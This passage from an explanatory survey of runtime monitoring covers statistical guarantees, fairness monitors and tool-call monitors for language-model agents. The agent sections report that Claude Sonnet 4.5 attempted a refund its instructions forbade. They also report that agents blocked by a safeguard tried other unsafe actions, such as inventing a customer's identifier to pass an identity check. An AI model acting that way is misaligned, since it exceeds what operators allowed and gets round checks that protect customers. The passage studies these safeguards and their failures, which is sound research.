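The error level is an average over many possible calibration sets and many possible runs. An engineer normally has one calibration set, and it may contain unusually easy runs. If the runs are independent and no two scores are equal, about one set of 99 runs in 40 produces a margin that fails more than 10% of the time. With 5,680 runs, the failure rate is almost always between 4% and 6%. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that a strict test would draw a new calibration set for every test run, but consider this unnecessary when the set is large.

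The 5% is also an average over situations. Suppose 90% of taxiing runs take place on dry ground and 10% on wet ground. A margin that fails in 1% of the dry runs and 41% of the wet ones fails in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5% of all runs. The guarantee holds, but 5% greatly understates the failure rate on wet ground. Bensalem and colleagues similarly define the error rate of a learned component by weighting each input by its probability in use, which engineers call the operational profile. If the profile changes, so does the error rate, even if the component stays the same.

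The 5% also does not apply to the certified runs alone. Suppose a monitor certifies only 100 of 1,000 runs. The guarantee allows about 50 wrong bounds among the 1,000, and all 50 could be among the certified runs, in which case half of the certificates would be wrong. Lindemann and colleagues note that their probabilities are unconditional, so "at most a 5% chance of error" applies to the whole procedure, not to a run that has just received a certificate.

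Finally, the calculation covers one moment per run, chosen in advance. If a monitor makes a new forecast every tenth of a second, the probability of at least one wrong bound during a run can be well above 5%.

### When deployment differs from calibration

Engineers often calibrate in a simulator and then deploy the system in the real world, so the calibration and deployment runs are not exchangeable. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) keeps the guarantee by assuming that the two distributions differ by at most ε. One of the paper's measures of this difference is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If wet runs become 30% of all runs instead of 10% and nothing else changes, this distance is at most 0.2. In the example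 above, the margin would then fail in 13% of runs instead of 5%.

To compensate, the monitor uses a higher score as its margin. For the total variation distance, the general formula of Zhao and colleagues reduces to

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

The table applies this to the 99 invented scores, with the forecast whose predicted robustness value is 3.0 m:

| Tolerated shift ε | Position of the score | Margin | Lower bound |
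|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 1.8 m | 1.2 m |
| 0.02 | 97 | 2.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 0.04 | 99 | 3.4 m | −0.4 m |
| 0.05 | 100 | infinite | none |

The margin grows quickly because it comes to depend on the largest errors. Once ε reaches δ, more calibration data can't help, because failures that never occur in the calibration runs could account for the whole permitted 5%.

Zhao and colleagues set the error level at 20% in their experiments, which leaves more room to raise the margin. In one experiment, they added random noise to a simulated F-16's altitude, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in the test. They estimated the shift at 0.142, for which the formula moves the margin from the 1,601st to the 1,885th of 2,000 scores. When they applied conformal prediction directly to the robustness value, only the adjusted margin reached the required 80% coverage.

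In the other experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a small box, show it to a human inspector at moderate speed and put it down elsewhere. The shift moved the range of starting positions by 1 cm in two directions. The estimate for ε was 0.051, which raises the margin from the 1,201st to the 1,278th of 1,500 scores. At an error level of 5%, even this shift would have left no finite margin.

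The assumption about ε is also hard to check. Zhao and colleagues estimated ε for the robot from 800 runs under each set of conditions, but only to validate the method. An engineer with 800 runs from deployment could calibrate on those instead. For practical use, Zhao and colleagues suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter, which means the guarantee depends on a number the engineer has chosen rather than measured.

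Zhao and colleagues' version of the indirect method is less conservative than the original because it does not split the allowed probability of error among the time steps. It divides the prediction error at each step by a typical size for that step and uses the largest result as the run's only score. They also describe how to widen the margin when a second predictor forecasts a large error. This helps in difficult situations such as the wet taxiway, although the guarantee still holds only on average.

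### One monitor for many rules

Lindemann and colleagues' predictor forecasts altitudes or offsets, so a new rule requires new scores but no retraining. This works because the system can measure those quantities. A monitor that has only camera images could learn to estimate one rule's robustness value directly from the images, but its output would apply only to that rule. Changing "keep clear of pedestrians for the last four steps" to "for the last sixteen steps" would require retraining and recalibrating the monitor.

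Hoxha and colleagues instead train a single network to estimate a fixed list of building blocks, called atoms. Their rules refer to the past, so the monitor does not need to forecast. The uncertainty comes from inferring distances and speeds from images. Each atom combines one quantity, such as the clearance in front, with a look-back window and either "always" or "at some moment". Seven quantities, five windows and two operators give 70 atoms. The list of the atoms' 70 robustness values is called the semantic basis.

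The monitor can evaluate any rule that joins atoms with "and" or "or" by taking minimums and maximums. Suppose the network estimates 1.4 for "the front was always clear in the last four steps" and 0.9 for the same statement about the left, with a margin of 0.5 for both. Subtracting the margin gives lower bounds of 0.9 and 0.4. The rule that both areas were clear then has a lower bound of 0.4, and the rule that at least one was clear has a lower bound of 0.9. A minimum or maximum never falls when one of its inputs rises, so if the bounds on the atoms are correct, the bounds on all combined rules are correct. A single calibration that uses the largest scaled error over all atoms as the score therefore covers every such rule at once.

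Hoxha and colleagues prove that no smaller list is enough for this kind of calculation. Each atom is itself a permitted rule, so if the monitor can evaluate every rule from a list, that list must determine the value of every atom.

They compare this design with a rolling monitor, which estimates only the seven current values and stores them. For a window of 16 steps, it keeps 119 numbers. It has an easier learning task and can evaluate rules outside the fixed list, but its margin has to cover the worst error at any step in the window. The table shows results at an error level of 10% for a simulated robot that crosses the paths of three pedestrians. The rule, which was true at practically every moment, is that the front stayed clear:

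| Look-back window | Margin, semantic basis | Margin, rolling | Moments certified, semantic basis | Moments certified, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.33 | 0.21 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| 4 steps | 0.39 | 0.38 | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| 16 steps | 0.56 | 2.25 | 87.4% | 60.0% |

Over 16 steps, the semantic basis needed a margin only a quarter as wide. An older approach, which splits the error level among all the values a rule uses, needed a margin of 6.68 and certified 36.2% of moments. The semantic basis had the smaller margin for all three windows on recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real driving data. Hoxha and colleagues drew these recordings as simple overhead images, so the test did not use real camera images.

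Each of these margins is specific to one rule. The monitor recomputes them from stored scores, without new data or training. The results therefore show that the network can be reused, but not how many moments the monitor would certify if all rules shared one margin.

The Waymo results also show that a monitor can keep its average error rate within the permitted limit and still wrongly certify many of the unsafe moments. For one safety-critical rule, about 960 of every 1,000 moments were safe and 40 were not. The semantic-basis monitor certified 850 as safe, of which about 13 were unsafe. Those 13 were 1.3% of all moments, within the permitted 10%, but 32% of the unsafe ones. The rolling monitor certified fewer moments, 719 in 1,000, and wrongly certified about 10% of the unsafe ones.

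Hoxha and colleagues also offer a stronger guarantee that covers every moment of a run. Its margin comes from the worst error in each calibration run. With this guarantee, neither monitor issued a wrong certificate in the tests, but the semantic-basis monitor certified the same rule at 52% of moments, down from 85%. For another rule, which was true 62% of the time, the share fell from 32.6% to 4.3%.

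### Risk estimates from a learned Markov model

A monitor that estimates the risk in the current situation would avoid some of this averaging, but it needs a model of how the system behaves. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn a hidden Markov model from simulation runs. This is a Markov chain whose states the monitor can't see directly, together with the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor uses the observations so far to compute how likely each state is, and from that the probability of a violation within a given number of steps.

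Learned probabilities are uncertain, so their model stores a range for each one and the monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. Take an aircraft that is about to land while a vehicle waits beside the runway. Suppose the vehicle enters the runway with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The camera reports a vehicle on the runway in 90% of cases when one is there and in 20% when none is. If the camera reports one, the probability that the runway is really blocked is

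0.9q / (0.9q + 0.2(1 − q))

where q is the probability that the vehicle enters. This is 33% for q = 0.1 and 66% for q = 0.3. The monitor reports 66%, so with an alarm threshold of 50% it would warn the crew.

Each range starts almost as wide as possible and shrinks as data comes in. If the system was in a state N times and moved from there to a particular next state k times, the usual update for both ends of the range is

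new limit = (n × old limit + k) / (n + N)

where n is the weight of the earlier evidence. With a range from 0.01 to 0.99, a weight of 10, and 20 moves in 100 visits, the new range is 0.18 to 0.27. If the new data contradict the range, the algorithm can give the earlier evidence less weight.

Ranges stay wide for a long time in states that the system rarely enters. The algorithm therefore looks for sequences of observations where the highest and lowest possible risk are far apart, and starts more simulations from the states that produce them. In one test with two robots, this gave an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. In a small version of the landing problem, it made little difference.

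Skurka and colleagues compared the monitors with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities. In another test with the two robots, a model with single probabilities instead of ranges underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the model with ranges almost always overestimated it. The ranges matter most for rare dangers. In a problem built around states that are very hard to reach, the model with single probabilities sometimes assigned a low risk to highly dangerous sequences.

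A monitor that used conformal prediction did much worse in this comparison. Skurka and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that the system behaves without randomness, so the result is not evidence against the method of Lindemann and colleagues. The model with ranges was slower, taking about 20 milliseconds per risk estimate in one test, compared with 1.6 for the conformal monitor.

The Markov model's guarantee is also weaker when data is limited. Its ranges converge on the true probabilities as the number of simulations grows without limit, but the method provides no probability that a range contains the true value after, say, 1,000 runs. The proof assumes that engineers know all the relevant states and which moves between them are possible. When Skurka and colleagues left some variables out of a model of the game snakes and ladders, their monitor sometimes underestimated the risk.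 On a landing problem with 10,760 states, every method they tried gave estimates far from the ideal ones.

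## Decision systems monitored for rates across many decisions

Suppose a bank's learned model approves 60% of the loan applicants from group A and 52% of those from group B. If a rule requires the bank to treat the groups equally, the model may be breaking it, but no single decision breaks it, because the bank is allowed to refuse any individual applicant. The monitor therefore has to measure approval rates over many decisions, unlike a predictive monitor for a car or an aircraft, which estimates whether one run will obey a rule.

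Requiring equal rates across groups is a form of group fairness. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people be treated similarly, so that two nearly identical applicants get the same decision.

### Requirements that relate several runs

For most rules in runtime verification, one trace is enough to decide whether a run complied, but individual fairness requires comparing runs. If each application is a separate run, refusing an applicant with a credit score of 700 violates the requirement only if the model approved, or would have approved, a nearly identical applicant. Computer scientists call a requirement on several runs taken together a hyperproperty. A standard example from security is non-interference, which requires that two runs that differ only in their secret inputs look the same to an outsider.

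Two runs can prove a violation of individual fairness or non-interference, but no fixed number of runs can prove that two approval probabilities differ. Even when the probabilities are equal, chance can produce any finite series of approvals and refusals, and observing more decisions only makes a misleading series less likely.

In practice, a monitor usually reads one long trace of successive applicants, so it compares parts of that trace. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns 1 if two people from different groups with the same credit score got different decisions within a window of ten observations, and 0 otherwise. A monitor can estimate the average of this function, which is a rate. But the window misses similar people who apply far apart. Comparing all of 10,000 applicants with each other would require about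 50 million comparisons, and some applicants would still have no one similar to be compared with.

A tester can create the missing counterpart by submitting the same application with only the group changed. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, mention work by Baum and colleagues that combines monitoring with generated inputs to find violations of individual fairness. They also mention a method that certifies individual fairness through robustness, the requirement that a small change to an input does not change the output. Robustness also compares runs, so a monitor that only observes the system has the same difficulty checking it.

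Even for group fairness, it matters whether a rate describes one run or an average over runs. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. If a program picks a coin at random and then tosses only that one, heads and tails are equally likely before it starts, but every run is heavily biased. The guarantees of predictive monitors rely on this kind of average over runs, but a bank that picked at random which group to favour would also be fair on average while favouring one group in every run. The 2025 paper therefore defines fairness by the long-term rates in the run that the monitor observes.

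### Counting with an error bound

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, treat the decision system as a black box that produces a sequence of events. For a bank, the events are the applicant's group, the decision and, if the bank grants the loan, whether the applicant repays it. They assume that the events follow a Markov chain with unknown but fixed probabilities, which rules out retraining. An engineer writes the fairness property as arithmetic on these probabilities:

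| Property | Expression | Value for a fair bank |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | approval rate of A − approval rate of B | 0 |
| Disparate impact | approval rate of A ÷ approval rate of B | 1 |
| Equal opportunity | the same difference as in demographic parity, but only among people who would repay | 0 |

For rates of 60% and 52%, demographic parity has the value 0.08 and disparate impact the value 1.15.

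To estimate the difference in approval rates between groups A and B, the monitor records 1 for each approval and 0 for each refusal. It pairs a decision about group A with one about group B, subtracts to get −1, 0 or 1, and averages the results over all pairs. The order of independent decisions carries no information, so the monitor can store counts instead of the ordered decisions and generate a random order when it needs one.

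The monitor then puts an interval around the average with Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent values all lie in a range of width r, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true mean differs from their average by at most

ε = r · √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

This holds whatever the distribution of the values within the range.

### The same gap with 1,000 and with 10,000 decisions

Suppose the bank has decided 1,000 applications from each group and approved 600 and 520 of them. The observed rates certainly differ. The question is whether the model's underlying probabilities differ or whether chance produced the gap. The pairs range from −1 to 1, so r = 2, and for a confidence of 95%, δ = 0.05. The error bound is

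ε = 2 · √(3.69 / 2,000) = 0.086

The interval is 8 ± 8.6 percentage points, or −0.6 to 16.6. It contains zero, so the monitor cannot determine whether the underlying rates differ. With 10,000 decisions per group and the same observed rates, the bound falls to 2.7 points and the interval is 5.3 to 10.7, so the monitor can report that the model favours group A.

With this gap, the interval first excludes zero at about 1,150 decisions per group. Halving its width takes four times as many decisions. The smaller group determines the number of pairs, so if 5% of applicants belong to group B, 10,000 pairs require about 200,000 applications.

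The first sample is too small for this monitor but large enough for some other methods. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the two groups' averages, instead of to pairs, gives ± 6.1 points for 1,000 decisions per group, which excludes zero. The usual statistical approximation, which estimates the spread from the data, gives ± 4.3. An older approach that computes a separate interval for each rate and then combines them gives ± 9.4. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose inequalities are conservative and expect bounds designed for specific fairness properties to be tighter.

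### Why checking after every decision needs a stronger bound

As with the predictive monitors, the 95% applies to one check planned in advance. A monitor that updates its interval after every decision has many more chances to be wrong, although the probability of an error rises more slowly than it would with separate batches because the checks share data. Henzinger and colleagues prove for a fair coin that if the monitor never stops, an interval from Hoeffding's inequality will almost surely miss the true value at some point. An auditor who waits for the first interval that excludes zero would eventually accuse even a fair bank, though possibly only after a very long time.

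The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among all checks. Check number t gets the share

δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²)

which is 3.0% for the first check, 0.8% for the second and 0.3% for the third. The shares of infinitely many checks add up to exactly 5%, so the probability of even one wrong interval is at most 5%. For fully observed systems such as the bank, the 2025 paper uses a more refined bound with the same guarantee. For the two samples, its formula gives:

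| Decisions per group | Interval valid for one planned check | Interval valid at every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.6 to 16.6 | −10.9 to 26.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 to 10.7 | 1.8 to 14.2 |

The intervals are more than twice as wide, but the larger sample still settles the question.

### Simulated loans and college admissions

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated loans and a simulated college. The college admits everyone whose exam grade reaches a cutoff, and students can pay for private lessons to reach it. The monitored property, social burden, is the average amount that truly qualified students spend. If half of them spend nothing, 30% spend one unit and 20% spend two, the social burden is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 units. The monitor observes each student's spending and estimates this average.

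They also built a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior belief about the probabilities and updates it with each event. On a 2017 laptop, the average times per update were:

| Test | Hoeffding monitor | Bayesian monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, demographic parity | 13.0 µs | 29.3 µs |
| Loans, equal opportunity | 21.6 µs | 31.0 µs |
| College, social burden | 53.8 µs | 184.6 µs |

This overhead would be negligible for a bank that makes a decision every second. The Bayesian monitor reaches a precise estimate sooner if its prior is accurate. With other priors, its intervals often did not contain the true value. Henzinger and colleagues reply that a Bayesian estimate is only meant to be correct relative to its prior, but that dependence makes it a poor basis for settling a dispute between a bank and its regulator.

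### Outcomes that never arrive

Equal opportunity concerns people who would repay, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have done so. Henzinger and colleagues rewrite the property with Bayes' rule. For each group, the approval rate among people who would repay is

(share approved × share of approved applicants who repay) / share of all applicants who would repay

The monitor can estimate both factors in the numerator. It cannot estimate the denominator, so the method assumes that someone already knows it.

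This assumption can change the verdict. Suppose that in both groups 90% of the approved applicants repay. If 80% of all applicants in each group would repay, the rates are 0.60 × 0.90 / 0.80 = 67.5% for group A and 0.52 × 0.90 / 0.80 = 58.5% for group B, a gap of 9 points. If only 70% of group B would repay, its rate is 66.9% and the gap almost disappears. The bank's records are the same in both cases, so more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. To learn what share of all applicants would repay, the bank would have to grant some loans at random or find the figure elsewhere.

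### Outcomes that arrive after two years

Baumeister and colleagues tested a monitor on real data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. US courts use such predictions when they set bail or sentences. The news organisation ProPublica had analysed the tool's predictions for Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones.

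Baumeister and colleagues wrote rules for monitoring COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, in RTLola, a language for calculations on streams of timestamped events. The rules check equalized odds by comparing the share of defendants rated high-risk across groups, separately for those who reoffended and those who did not. In neither case may the share differ between groups by more than 10 percentage points. Because the predictions cover two years, the monitor keeps a record of each defendant for 730 days before counting the prediction as right or wrong.

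The first counts are unreliable because they rest on a few people. The monitor reduces their influence with a prior estimate rather than an interval, using the same weighted update that Skurka and colleagues apply to the limits of their probability ranges. For COMPAS, the prior estimate is 0.5 with a weight κ of 100, which amounts to adding 100 imaginary people to each group, 50 of them rated high-risk. If 15 of the first 20 real reoffenders are rated high-risk, the estimate is 65/120, or 54%, instead of 75%.

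The monitor could not give a verdict for the first two years. It then detected unfairness in less than a month, and the gap stayed far above the threshold. Baumeister and colleagues give the initial delay little weight because such tools remain in use for a long time. But an alarm two years after the first screenings would have come after every screening in this data set, though still over a year before ProPublica published its findings in 2016.

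The dampened estimate comes with no stated probability of error, so the engineer has to tune κ and the threshold. In simulated university admissions with a threshold of 0.1 and κ set to 80, the monitor raised 187 times as many alarms about random selection as about an algorithm designed to equalise acceptance rates. With κ set to 30, it raised only about 6 times as many. *Stream-Based Monitoring* recommends using such simulations to choose the settings. *FairMon* (2026) is a newer tool for monitoring and visualising fairness.

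The choice of property matters as much as the settings. Suppose one department of a university accepts 60% of its applicants and another 20%, with no difference between men and women. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the first department, and the rest to the second, the university accepts 52% of the men and 28% of the women. A monitor of demographic parity would raise an alarm, but one that compares rates within each department would not. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Someone has to decide beforehand which factors, such as the choice of department, may legitimately explain a difference.

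### Populations and models that change

A monitor that averages over its whole history reacts slowly to change. Suppose a bank treats both groups equally for 10,000 decisions each, then retrains its model and opens a gap of 8 points. After another 1,000 decisions per group, the average gap is only 0.7 points. The interval for one planned check would not exclude zero until about 4,000 decisions per group after the change, compared with about 1,150 for a monitor that started afresh. Restarting or using only recent decisions shortens the delay but discards data, which makes the interval wider.

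The decisions can also change the population. If a bank gives loans to equal shares of both groups, more borrowers in the poorer group may be unable to repay. Their credit scores then fall, and a policy that looked fair widens the gap between the groups. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) monitor the current difference between the groups' average credit scores instead of an average over the past.

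Their monitor needs a rule for how each event changes the average score. If a repayment raises a person's score by 1 point and a default lowers it by 1, each event moves the average of a group of N people by 1/N points. In a group of 1,000, 300 repayments and 500 defaults lower the average by 0.2 points. The monitor combines these changes with the scores of the applicants it has observed, and again reports an estimate with an error bound. It does not require information about the bank's policy or about who will repay.

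This works only if the rule for the changes is right. Real credit scores depend on much more than one loan, and people move in and out of a population for other reasons. The method also assumes that repayment or default happens in the same step as the decision, which leaves out the delay that dominates the COMPAS case. The tests used two simulations, one of a bank and one of an authority that divides a limited number of inspections among several places.

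### Whether a program has learned enough

Rules about learning also concern many events, because no single action shows whether a reinforcement-learning program has had enough experience. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) monitors three properties of the training phase. Its monitor reads a log that records the situation, action, reward and next situation for every step. From the log it estimates the value of the program's current policy, which is the total reward to expect from each situation, with later rewards counting less.

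- Quality of learning measures how uncertain the estimated value still is. In their example, the estimated bias must be below 5% of the value and the standard deviation below 2%, in every situation.
- Distance to the optimal policy is the value of the current policy divided by that of the best one. The monitor computes a 95% interval for this ratio, and the example requires the lower end to be at least 50% and the upper end at least 70%.
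- Time to learn is the predicted number of steps until the program has evaluated a new policy. It must stay below a limit that the engineer chooses.

The example is a fictional police department whose program learns where to send a patrol car in each of six hourly shifts. With three areas there are 18 situations, and three possible actions in each give 54 combinations. The monitor reports "unverified" until every combination has occurred at least once. It then typically reports "violated" until the log is long enough for the uncertainty to fall below the limits. This verdict can change as the log grows, whereas a violation of the iterator rule is final.

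The predicted learning time assumes the largest possible initial error. With rewards from 0 to 3 and a discount of 0.5 per step, this is 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. At the example's learning rate, each full update multiplies the error by 0.625, so about 10.2 updates bring it below 0.05. If each relevant situation comes up once in a night of six shifts, that takes about 61 steps. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho report a prediction of 62 steps, and about 30 were enough in their test run. They call the estimate rough because repeated visits to a situation are not equivalent to updating all situations at once.

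The method works only for problems with a finite set of situations and actions, so it does not yet cover deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks handle continuous quantities. The monitor must also store the log and have access to the policy. If the environment changes, the monitor has to relearn how the environment behaves before it can predict precisely.

### Acting before the verdict

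A monitor of rates relies on decisions that have already been made about people. If the gap is a constant 8 points, the interval that is valid at every check excludes zero after roughly 5,900 decisions per group. By then, the bank has refused about 470 people in group B whom it would have approved at group A's rate. An alarm can protect later applicants, and the bank could reopen the earlier cases. In decisions about jail, however, reopening a case cannot give a defendant back the time already spent there.

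Some researchers therefore combine monitoring with enforcement. Baumeister and colleagues mention fairness shields by Cano and colleagues, which resemble the shields that block unsafe steering actions. Henzinger and colleagues say their own enforcement tools can alter an AI system's decisions when necessary. Unlike their monitors, these tools require precise knowledge of the probabilities of the system's inputs and outputs.

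Enforcement can control the observed rates without waiting for an interval to exclude zero. For example, a program could have reduced the gap in the first sample from 8 to 5 points by approving 30 of the 480 people in group B whom the model refused. But if it chose those 30 by approving the next applicants whenever the gap grew too large, two people with identical applications could get different decisions because they applied on different days, which would violate the requirement to treat similar people alike.

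## Language-model agents monitored through their tool calls

A monitor of approval rates needs many decisions before it can report a violation, but a shop's customer-service agent can break a rule with a single refund. Such an agent is a large language model that can call functions, known as tools. The model writes a tool call with the function's name and arguments, and a separate program runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. For example, the call `refund(account = 17, order = 503)` pays back the price of an order. Although the model uses learned weights to choose the call, the call itself is an ordinary program event, like `next()` in the iterator example.

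Rules about the order of events can catch an agent's errors because an agent that makes a forbidden refund leaves a different trace from one that doesn't. They can't catch a classifier's errors, since its trace is the same whether its output is right or wrong. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, add that an agent's reasoning affects other systems only through its tool calls. A monitor that reads every call can therefore ignore the reasoning.

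### One refund rule on two runs

Suppose the shop's policy is that the agent may make a refund only after an identity check on the same account. Let ◆ φ mean that φ held at some earlier step. The policy is then

G ∀a ( refund(a) → ◆ verified(a) )

At every step and for every account a, the agent may refund a only if an identity check has already confirmed a. Without "for every account a", the formula would be G (refund → ◆ verified), and confirming one customer would allow refunds to everyone. A logic with variables like a is called first-order.

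Here are two runs:

| Step | Permitted run | Forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | check_identity(account = 17), result "confirmed" | check_identity(account = 17), result "confirmed" |
| 2 | get_order(order = 503) | get_order(order = 611) |
| 3 | refund(account = 17, order = 503) | refund(account = **42**, order = 611) |

The monitor keeps a set of confirmed accounts, which starts empty. In both runs, step 1 adds account 17 and step 2 changes nothing. At step 3 the monitor looks up the refund's account in the set. It finds 17 in the permitted run and lets the call through. It does not find 42 in the forbidden run, so it returns the verdict "violated". The monitor reads the call before the refund program runs, so it can still block the payment.

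If a failed identity check counted as "verified", anyone could get a refund after one wrong answer. The formula also doesn't check that the order belongs to the account number the agent supplies. If order 611 belongs to account 42 and the agent calls `refund(account = 17, order = 611)`, the formula holds, but customer 17 receives the money for customer 42's purchase. To prevent this, the monitor must look up the order's owner in the shop's database.

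### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system that combines such rules with database lookups and enforces them as the model produces its text. Its specification language has five basic forms, each with conditions on the calls' arguments:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before(A, B) | every call to A has an earlier call to B |
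| After(A, B) | every call to A has a later call to B |
| Seq(A, B) | a call to A and then a call to B must occur |
| Forall(A) | every call to A meets a condition |
| Exists(A) | at least one call to A meets a condition |

Engineers can join rules about tool calls with "and", "or" and "not", but the combinations may forbid more than intended. Suppose a refund requires an identity check and then a manager's approval. Before(refund, approval) together with Before(approval, identity check) enforces this, but it also forbids any approval without a prior identity check, even in conversations that involve no refund.

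Adapted from a rule that Kamath and colleagues print for reading order details, the refund policy becomes

before( refund(order = o), True, f: check_identity(email = .*), output(f) != "not found" && state(owner(o)) == output(f) )

"True" means that the rule applies to every refund, and ".*" stands for any email address. The term output(f) is the account number that the identity check returned, and state(owner(o)) is the result of a database lookup. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, with t and t′ for positions in the trace:

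∀t ( tool(t) = refund → ∃t′ < t ( tool(t′) = check_identity and output(t′) ≠ "not found" and output(t′) = owner(order(t)) ) )

In the forbidden run, t is 3. The only earlier identity check, at t′ = 1, outputs 17, but the owner of order 611 is 42, so no t′ meets the condition.

Before the tool runs, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and passes the trace and the rule to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Z3 looks for a continuation of the trace that would satisfy the rule. None exists here, because later calls can't change what happened before step 3, so Agent-C rejects the call. In temporal logic, the standard definition of a violated rule is one that no continuation of the trace can satisfy. If Z3 gives no answer within its two-minute limit, the published algorithm also rejects the call.

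If a model's weights are public, Agent-C can control how it generates each token, a short piece of text. The model writes the tool's name and then one argument at a time, so Agent-C can discard an argument of the wrong type and keep the rest. If the finished call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model choose again from the tool's name onward, with a penalty on the rejected choice. Commercial providers don't give out the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C resends the whole prompt. If no attempt succeeds, it adds an error message that the model can read before its next call.

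In a comparison on a small open model, controlling which tokens the model generated required up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than sending the prompt again. It also completed more of the shop tasks, 42% compared with 37%.

No single call can break an After rule, such as one requiring an agent to close every file it opens, because the agent could still close the file later. Agent-C therefore checks these rules when the model tries to finish, and ends the session with an error if a file is still open. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant, and that every session that ends without an error has met all its rules. A session that ends with an error may leave the file open. The proof assumes that no other program changes the database between the lookup and the call.

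### Full conformance and its effect on task success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). Another language model plays the customer. They translated the policy document for each setting into rules and measured conformance, the share of runs that broke none of them. With Agent-C it was 100% for all five models they tried. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table gives percentages for three of the models:

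| Model and setting | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

The 100% conformance is expected from the proof, which covers the rules as the engineers wrote them, so a lower number would have pointed to a bug. The monitor's effect on task success is more informative, because blocking every call would also give 100% conformance.

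Success rose in every row, partly because a run that breaks a rule does not count as a success. Without Agent-C, Qwen3-32B broke a rule in 62.3% of the shop runs, so its success rate could not have exceeded 37.7%. With Agent-C it reached 53.3%, so at least some runs that would have broken a rule became proper successes. The gains for the two stronger models are small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.5 points on the airline tasks, which is less than one task in 50.

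Agent-C did better than two other safeguards in most comparisons. On the shop tasks with Qwen3-32B, conformance was 84% with AgentSpec, which triggers hand-written rules on single events, and 77% with DynaGuard, a second language model that judges whether the agent follows a policy written in English. On the airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec had higher task success than Agent-C (38.7% versus 35.8%) but only 79% conformance. Tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C than with no safeguard.

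In one τ-bench task, a customer insists on a refund to a different payment account from the one used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it. For each setting, Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. On the 17 shop tasks, the same model completed the forbidden request in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

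### Checks before and during execution

Agents may still fail at their tasks when a safeguard blocks unsafe calls. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe a τ-bench experiment in which a safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. After a block, the agents tried other unsafe actions, such as inventing a customer's identifier to pass an identity check. Dantas and colleagues call the resulting loss of task success the verifier tax. They attribute Agent-C's better result to its search for a permitted alternative after each rejection. The rule itself may also help, because an invented identifier doesn't match the order's owner unless the agent guesses it correctly.

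One survey covers 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce the behaviour of language-model agents. Temporal logic is the most common formal basis, used in 13 of them. Only eight studies check an agent while it runs, and seven of those also intervene. Another 15 check a plan before the agent carries it out, when nothing irreversible has happened yet, but most of these need a workflow fixed in advance, such as a diagram of all permitted steps. AgentProof, for example, checks diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, and 55% of the 18 workflows it checked failed a requirement for human sign-off. Such methods can't be used on an agent that chooses each call after reading the previous result, because it has no fixed workflow.

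Run-time checks guarantee only that the next step or next few steps follow the rules. An agent can therefore obey every rule and still reach a point from which no permitted call completes the task.

Dantas and colleagues rate their certainty in the evidence as very low for seven of their survey's nine main findings, including the verifier tax, which comes from a single study. When they repeated their search, they found ten eligible earlier papers that they had missed the first time.

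### Contracts for sessions that end

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which describes an agent's duties as contracts. As in design by contract, each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its behavior. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent stays within them. If the service supplies an invalid limit and the agent exceeds the proper one, the monitor reports a broken assumption rather than a broken guarantee. It blocks the call whichever of the two is broken.

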